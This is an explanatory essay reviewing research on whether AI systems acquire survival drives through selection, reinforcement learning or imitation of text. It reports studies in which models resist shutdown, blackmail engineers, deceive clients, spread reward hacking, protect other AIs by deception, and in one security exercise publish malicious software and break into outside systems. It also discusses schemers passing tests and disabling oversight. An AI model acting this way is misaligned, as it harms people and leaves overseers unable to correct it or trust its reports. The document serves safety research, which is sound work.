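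Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost them 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the computer picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the same language model rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation".

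These rules put both populations under strong pressure. To avoid losing money, an agent in the first market had to answer at least 80 per cent of problems correctly, but the agents began at 37 per cent. In the second market, an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens per answer, but the agents began at about 309. In either market, an average agent from the first round would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

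The third condition, which was neutral, had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the computer replaced two randomly chosen agents with mutated copies of other randomly chosen agents. Without this comparison, readers could mistake an effect of rewriting the prompts for an effect of selection. If the language model tended to make prompts longer and more careful, for example, accuracy could rise even if accurate agents had no advantage.

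Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table shows averages across the runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but with only ten runs they could still reflect a real bias in the rewriting. By the last round, both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition in accuracy, but only the market that charged for tokens differed significantly in token use. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection, and leave open what caused the rise in token use in the market that fined errors.

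Ancestry is also evidence of selection. When tokens cost money, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent in eight of the ten runs. This never happened in the neutral condition, even though about as many agents were replaced per round. The surviving prompts also differed greatly between the two markets. Some in the first included instructions to double-check calculations, while prompts in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

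### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens because accuracy was correlated with token use, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. Language models usually do better at long calculations when they write out the steps, so prompts that made agents write less also made them less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in all three conditions. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection had not created it.

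This is the mechanism behind the earlier example, in which customers who choose AI systems for capability also get resistance to shutdown. The experiment shows that this can happen quickly in a population of language-model agents. It did not test whether resistance to shutdown is correlated with capability.

Selection changed the population's behaviour without any agent reasoning about its own success. Nobody told the agents how the market paid, that they had a balance or that they could go bankrupt. They also received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned these changes. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

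It did so, however, with prompts varied by a language model that had learned from human writing how a rigorous mathematician and a silent calculator might behave. The researchers set the market's rules but did not choose individual agents, so the experiment falls between human-directed and open selection.

Hendrycks could point out that selection produced a harmful trait that nobody wanted. Pilgrim and colleagues say the cheap, useless agents resemble the agents Hendrycks calls selfish. Boudry and Friederich could reply that the two populations moved in opposite directions because the rewards differed. They could add that a company that checked the answers would soon stop using a calculator that was wrong 90 per cent of the time. This makes the example most worrying in settings where nobody checks the answers.

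Traits that selection doesn't reward may also drift. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied small models that each wrote a program, which then trained a new model to write the same program. Copying errors acted as mutations. In one lineage, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited the change. When selection acted on only part of the program, that part adapted and the rest drifted.

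Hintze adds that a model that copies its own parameter file cannot evolve, because the copy is perfect. This is somewhat reassuring about the experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines, but only if the copies also have the same prompts and memories. The agents in the arithmetic markets all had identical parameters and still evolved through their prompts.

Population size can also affect which behaviour selection favours. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines games in which language models contribute towards a shared target, and meeting it protects the whole group from a possible loss. When the population was the size of a single group, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because it did better than the others in its group. In populations of about seven or eight agents or more, selection favoured a different model when the risk of loss was moderate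 or high. The result changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the candidate models. Even when the game's rules are fixed, it can be hard to predict which disposition selection will favour.

### What a test for a survival drive would need

Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure a survival drive, and their agents had little opportunity to show one. The agents had no information about any threat to them, and their only tool was for submitting answers. A test for a survival drive would have to give agents some way to affect their own survival, such as a tool that postponed the closure of their account. The agents' prompts would also have to differ in how readily they led agents to use that tool, and those differences would have to be heritable.

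Researchers would then need to decide what counts as self-preservation. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which scores the behaviour of agents in a simulated community, counts an action as self-preservation if its main goal is to avoid an imminent loss such as death or starvation, and as power-seeking if its main goal is control or resources beyond what short-term survival requires. These definitions are useful, but they require someone to judge what an action was for, which would be difficult if selection had produced the behaviour blindly.

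A comparison like the one in *Suicidal selection* would avoid this problem. In one condition, the tool would keep agents in the population for longer. In the other, it would look the same but have no effect on which agents the computer removed or copied. If tool use increased only in the first condition, researchers could attribute the increase to selection without deciding what any agent was trying to do.

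Experimenters would also have to measure the first generation, because some agents might use the tool from the start. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports survival behaviour in models that nobody had told to survive.

A drive also has to persist across situations. Researchers could move the last generation of agents to an unfamiliar task with a different threat, such as a message that a newer model will replace them, and see whether they still try to prevent it. To test whether selection produces a survival drive regardless of the reward, researchers could add a market that pays agents for shutting down on request. If agents in that market became easier to shut down over the generations, that would be evidence that what selection produces depends on the reward in this respect too.

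### Training a model to win an audience

In the arithmetic markets, the population changed because some agents went bankrupt and others supplied the prompts for their replacements. Each agent stayed the same throughout its life. Some experiments described in similar terms instead change a single model or agent in response to competition.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played 20 audience members, who each chose between the two messages. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

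The trained models usually beat their original versions, though not by much. Qwen improved most on social media, where it won 57.5 per cent of contests after training that included the comments. El and Zou also used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage it flagged before and after the same kind of training.

| Type of content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
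| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 to 29.9 | 23.0 to 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 to 7.2 | 5.1 to 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 to 4.8 | 7.8 to 5.5 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent, was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, though more than 95 per cent of its posts were still unflagged. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even though its posts became more popular. Popularity and falsehood were therefore often, but not always, linked in these experiments.

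False claims may have helped the messages win, or they may have been a side effect of a livelier style. In one example, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that was not in the product description and could well attract a buyer. But Qwen's misrepresentation in sales also rose when its sales hardly improved, which is harder to explain if the false claims persuaded buyers.

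Real people also somewhat preferred the trained model's writing, choosing its version 520 times out of 925 (56.2 per cent) when El and Zou showed them pairs of Llama's product descriptions.

The training selects among messages, keeping one and discarding the other, and changes the parameters of a single model. No model is eliminated or copied more often than its rivals. The experiment therefore supports the claim that competition for approval can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show what a population of competing models would become.

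### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between the two using only their public statements. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, could see the profiles and identified false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

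With no instructions about deception, the models won between 2 and 10 per cent of contracts before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 per cent after it. The share of GPT-5's turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. But the models had already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before they revised anything, compared with 90 to 98 per cent afterwards. The rewriting therefore made existing deception somewhat more frequent, though Ying and colleagues describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception.

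Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means that once almost everyone in a population uses it, a rare alternative cannot do better. Each agent made only one revision, which cannot establish that. In another version, the researchers steered the rewriting towards honesty, and Gemini won every contract. The auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini, compared with fewer than four for agents without such guidance.

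The whole change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, because every agent had exactly one successor, its own revised version, and so none had higher fitness than another. The agents also knew they were competing and could work out why they had lost. If they had learned to resist removal, instrumental reasoning would explain it at least as well as selection.

### Cheating that spreads without selection

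A behaviour can also become more common because agents copy what they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

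In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents said nothing about the fault, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12 per cent.

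Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This alone does not prove that agents copied their neighbours, because neighbours might have cheated for some other reason. In smaller experiments, Vaid controlled what each agent saw. In one, 44 per cent of agents cheated when their team's record contained no accepted cheats, and 96 per cent did when it contained one. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

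Cheating spread through the networks even though it did not help any agent last longer or leave more copies. The models' parameters never changed, and Vaid did not remove or replace any agents. Anyone who found a survival drive spreading through a group of AI agents would need to rule out that the agents had picked it up from one another's work before crediting selection. One way to do this is to prevent the agents from seeing that work, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

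The networks did not acquire a lasting disposition to cheat either. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted later cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. So if cheating did help agents leave successors, selection would have a much larger inherited difference in cheating to act on when successors inherited the whole conversation than when they inherited only the notes.

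## Where survival behaviour in language models comes from

Some language models already act to avoid shutdown, although nobody has selected them for it over many generations, the way Pilgrim and colleagues selected agents for accuracy or brevity. Drexler and Boudry both doubt that ordinary training gives a model a survival drive by default. The behaviour might come from training rewards, human writing, the model's reasoning about its task, or ambiguous test instructions.

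### Whether training is selection

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is closer to imitation than to selection. The model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and gradient descent makes the word that actually came next more likely. This works even if the model had given that word almost no chance, so the model doesn't have to produce variants for anyone to keep or discard.

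Reinforcement learning has more in common with selection. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned the most reward. Suppose an agent resists an interruption with probability *p*, and earns an average reward of *r*₁ when it resists and *r*₂ when it doesn't. Its expected reward is *p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₂. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of resisting, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), then training changes that parameter in proportion to:

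*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

This equals the covariance term in the Price equation, with attempts in place of systems and reward in place of fitness. If the agent resists 10 per cent of the time, and earns a reward of 1.1 when it resists and 1 when it doesn't, the term is 0.009, the same as in the earlier example of systems that resisted shutdown. The term is zero if *p* is zero, so training can't reinforce a behaviour that the agent never tries, just as selection can't spread a variant that doesn't exist.

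In reinforcement learning, an agent's attempts at a task don't reproduce. Every update changes the same set of parameters, so reinforcing a behaviour on one task can alter what the agent does on another. No model is copied more than its rivals, either. A survival drive that arose this way would count against the claim that such drives require selection among artificial systems. Someone could still defend a broader version of the claim that also counts selection among behaviours within a single model.

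### Why the same reward can fit different motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for any rubbish it sees. A pattern's influence depends on how much the model's actions would change without it. The theory predicts that patterns gain influence if they lead to behaviour that training rewards.

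Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second network that rates its work. Some of the tests contain mistakes, so an agent that wanted only to write correct code would lose some reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or wants its own influence to last.
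- A schemer has a long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and earns reward so that developers will release it and it can pursue that goal.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the second network.

A schemer would want to stay in operation as a means to its goal, like Omohundro's chess robot. A fitness-seeker that wanted lasting influence would want something close to survival for its own sake. A kludge might want neither. All three could behave identically during training, so we can't tell from a high reward whether a model has acquired a survival drive. The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) explains that the motives could still lead to very different behaviour after release. A model that wanted long-term power might then disable the systems people use to oversee it.

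Training might also turn a useful means into a habit. Gathering resources in a coding environment could help an agent earn reward, so training could reinforce it directly. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes a similar possibility, in which an imagined future system comes to pursue goals such as knowledge, power and resources that were associated with reward during its training. But long-term power after release comes too late to earn reward in training, so training could favour the pursuit of it only in a system that already sought such power and behaved well in order to get it.

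A model's eventual motives may depend on where it started. Mallen and Shlegeris think that pretraining still has a substantial effect on how current models behave, partly because many models never try the tricks that reinforcement learning would reward. The large number of possible long-term goals is a reason to expect scheming, since almost any of them could lead to it. But a schemer has to work out why earning reward would help, and training may favour patterns that skip this step.

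Testing could also favour one motive over another. Developers can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful and see whether it accepts. A model motivated by reward will accept and reveal its motive, while one whose goal is to be released has a reason to refuse. The second model could then pass the test, as programs in Avida passed Ofria's test by playing dead. But a scheming model might also mistake a test for a real opportunity and expose itself.

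The theory helps identify which motives training could favour, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has them. It also leaves out models' reflection on their own motives, which, according to the follow-up, might be the main cause of those motives in advanced systems.

### Survival in simulated worlds

Researchers have looked for a survival drive in language models by having them control simulated agents that can die. In Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, the agents lived on a grid. Moving used two units of energy and staying still used one, and agents died when they ran out. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

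In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either could kill the other and take its energy. In a separate test, an agent's instructions were to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. One version had a safe route. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on it would soon be fatal.

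| Model | Attacked when starving | Complied, safe route | Complied, lethal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 100% | 83% |

The paper's summary gives attack rates of over 80 per cent for "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o attacked that often. Every reported rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials. A rate of 83 per cent would then mean five attacks in six trials.

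A general survival drive should show up in both tests, but only GPT-4o showed strong signs of one in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time yet always headed into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but when it was starving it never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Avoiding the poison also doesn't show that an agent valued its life, since it could have avoided the poison only because it had to stay alive to collect the treasure.

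Masumori and Ikegami also added one sentence to the starving agents' prompt, describing them as players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 per cent to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when told it was playing a game. But the sentence might have changed the kind of character GPT-4o was imitating, and a disposition that mostly disappears after such a small change is a weak drive.

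The prompt listed killing among the available actions, which might have suggested it to the agents. But suggestions in the prompt can't explain every such result. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models under threat behaved riskily at a comparably high rate when the researchers removed the risky options from a list of choices, or removed the list itself.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour they saw to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Pasichnyk (2026) gives a similar explanation in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* and compares a model's training data to "genetic memory". In Pasichnyk's simulation, 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet could gather food, trade and fight, and had to consume a fixed amount of food each turn to stay alive. The number of trades rose from 11 or 12 when each agent needed two units a turn to 29 when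 it needed five. At seven units, the agents died so quickly that they made only eight trades.

Attacks did not become more common as survival got harder. They made up about 12 or 13 per cent of actions when food cost two units and 9 per cent when it cost seven. In another run, where food was cheap and the agents competed to reproduce, no agent attacked. A survival run with the same food cost had 76 attacks, but it also had a larger grid, lasted longer and offered different actions.

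Pasichnyk ran most versions only once. The claim that the behaviour comes from pretraining is also untested, because every agent used the same finished model, which had been trained further after pretraining. A better test would compare models trained on different text.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in a version of a test by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. In the test, asking for the next maths problem shuts the model down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away, without looking around first.

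Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 episodes when its instructions did not mention shutdown in advance, and in 84 per cent when they included a request to allow shutdown. In the other 16 per cent, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task, or at least save its progress. The team then clarified that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, and that the model should keep requesting problems. Gemini complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under these instructions, in 500 episodes each.

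In another version, the team waited until the models had submitted their answers before asking them to shut down, and all three complied every time. This suggests that they had resisted in order to finish the task, since models that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it.

One reader argued that this was still instrumental convergence, because the models recognised that shutdown would interfere with their task but gave priority to explicit instructions once they had them. A team member replied that working out how to protect one task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the latter. The results support Omohundro's account of why a system might resist shutdown, but they don't show that these models have a survival drive.

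The models may also not have treated the threat as real. Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the episodes where it failed to comply, and in 89 per cent of those where its instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance.

Palisade's own follow-up had more mixed results. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade told models in one prompt that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but o3 and Grok 4 still interfered with shutdown, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's prompts worked less well than its own. Palisade could hardly have stated the priority more clearly, so unclear priorities are probably not the whole explanation. Google DeepMind's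 prompts may have worked better because they gave more specific directions on how to comply.

### What a model treats as itself

Other tests have models judge whether a newer system should replace an existing one. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models remained biased against replacement even when explicitly told to accept it. The bias depended partly on whether the successor seemed to be a continuation of the current model. Calling the successor a competitor increased the bias by 5 percentage points, while calling it a fine-tuned version of the current model reduced it by 8.7 points in ordinary models and 16.5 in models that reason at length before answering.

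In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what models treated as themselves. They trained copies of five open models on 1,200 short exchanges about what the word "I" refers to. One set identified the model with its parameters, and others with its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. They removed anything that expressed a desire, an intention or a value judgement. For example, a model might learn that it ends when its parameters no longer exist anywhere, but not that this would be bad.

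The models then responded to proposals to end one of these things while keeping the others. Each version became more likely to reject the proposal that would end whatever it had learned to call "I". The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for parameters, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In 14 of the 20 other combinations of version and proposal, the rejection rate fell, so self-protection did not increase in general.

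The versions that identified with their parameters also approved their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 per cent of the time if an unrelated model would. This resembles Bostrom's point that copyable software might not care much about any one copy. However, these models learned this behaviour from statements about identity and did not need a long-term goal.

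No one rewarded these models for surviving or selected the ones that did. The experiment is therefore evidence that selection among systems isn't necessary for self-protective choices, although the models only chose between written options. It doesn't explain why the original models were willing to reject such proposals. It also doesn't show whether the trained models were imitating how people talk about death or reasoning from their new beliefs.

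Models may protect one another too. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which leading models defied instructions to protect other AI agents from shutdown or deletion. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they used deception to do so. We wouldn't expect this from a drive for individual survival. Imitation might explain it, because people often write about loyalty to their own kind. Selection could also favour protecting relatives, as it did in the Avida experiment on self-destruction, but nobody had selected these models for it.

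### Changing the reward and changing the text

If reinforcement learning tends to produce convergent instrumental goals, signs of them should become more common as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. They gave each version the same 76 written scenarios and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown, self-copying or hiding unwanted behaviour.

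Such reasoning appeared in 25.0 per cent of answers after the model had trained on example answers, and in 38.2 per cent after it had trained on pairs of better and worse ones. The share reached 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the first and last versions, but the researchers didn't test the versions in between, so they would have missed any similar rise.

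The height of the peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers there, compared with 88 per cent for the final version. The fall also doesn't prove that the model lost an underlying goal, because it may only have become less likely to put such reasoning into words.

Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning will strengthen the drives. The kind used here rewards answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. Resisting shutdown doesn't help a model solve an equation, so *r*₁ − *r*₂ in the formula above would be about zero. The experiment provides little evidence about agents that do long tasks and sometimes lose reward because someone interrupts them.

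Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text instead. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models then answered questions by choosing between two options, one of which was a misaligned action such as preserving oneself, acquiring resources or deceiving people. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option.

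| Pretraining text | Questions the invented documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is direct evidence that training on writing about AI affects a model's choices. The effect persisted after all the models had gone through the same later training. When instructed to behave well, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on writing about well-behaved AI.

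A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent don't show much of a preference for it. Adding examples of badly behaved AI made no difference on the other questions, and after the later training, the model given those examples did better than the ordinary one. The questions also covered much more than survival. The experiment is better evidence that good examples can reduce misaligned choices than that bad ones create a survival drive.

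In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about an earlier experiment in which AI models, facing a fictional dilemma, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. They attributed the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, rather than to training that had accidentally rewarded it. When Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In their view, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

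In a test of whether it would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Models without the extra documents also behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, which makes it less likely that the rewards had caused the blackmail.

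The case for pretraining is stronger here than in the simulations, because Kutasov and colleagues changed the text and saw the behaviour change. But this doesn't necessarily show that pretraining was the original cause, since a model that had worked out for itself that blackmail would keep it running might also stop after learning better principles.

### Reckless pursuit of a task

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

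In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, expecting its target to install it. Registering an account there required an email address, so the model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and briefly looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems eventually installed the package. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

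Looking for money to buy a phone number is a small example of acquiring resources to achieve another goal, much as Omohundro predicted. But the exercise didn't threaten the model's survival, and Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the task. None tried to hide what it had done. The models also showed no sign of a drive to keep going at any cost. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

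The models had trouble changing course. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It doesn't require the model to want anything, and it resembles the way chatbots build on their own earlier messages until a conversation gets stuck.

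Mythos 5 also interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. When separate copies of the model saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79 per cent to have come from real systems, but during the incident it clearly recognised this about 1 per cent of the time. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. So Mythos 5 seems to have had a disposition to pursue its task recklessly, rather than to survive. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause. This kind of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on.

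### Causes, predictions and results

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about means | Models resist shutdown when it would stop them finishing a task, but not afterwards | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini behaved this way. Protecting other models is harder to explain. |
| Reinforcement learning | Self-preserving behaviour grows during training if it helps earn reward | Such reasoning rose and then fell in OLMo-3, but its training gave it little reason to survive. |
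| Selection among copies | Self-preserving behaviour grows over generations if it helps models last or leave copies | Untested in language models. Pilgrim and colleagues selected for accuracy and low cost instead. |
| Imitation of text | Different text leads to different behaviour, even with the same rewards | Tice and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues both found this, mostly by adding good examples. |
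| A self-reinforcing pattern | Models carry on with what they are doing, even when nothing threatens them | Claude Mythos 5 did this with its task. It didn't try to preserve itself. |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance disappears when the instructions are clear | It did in Google DeepMind's tests, but only partly in Palisade's. |
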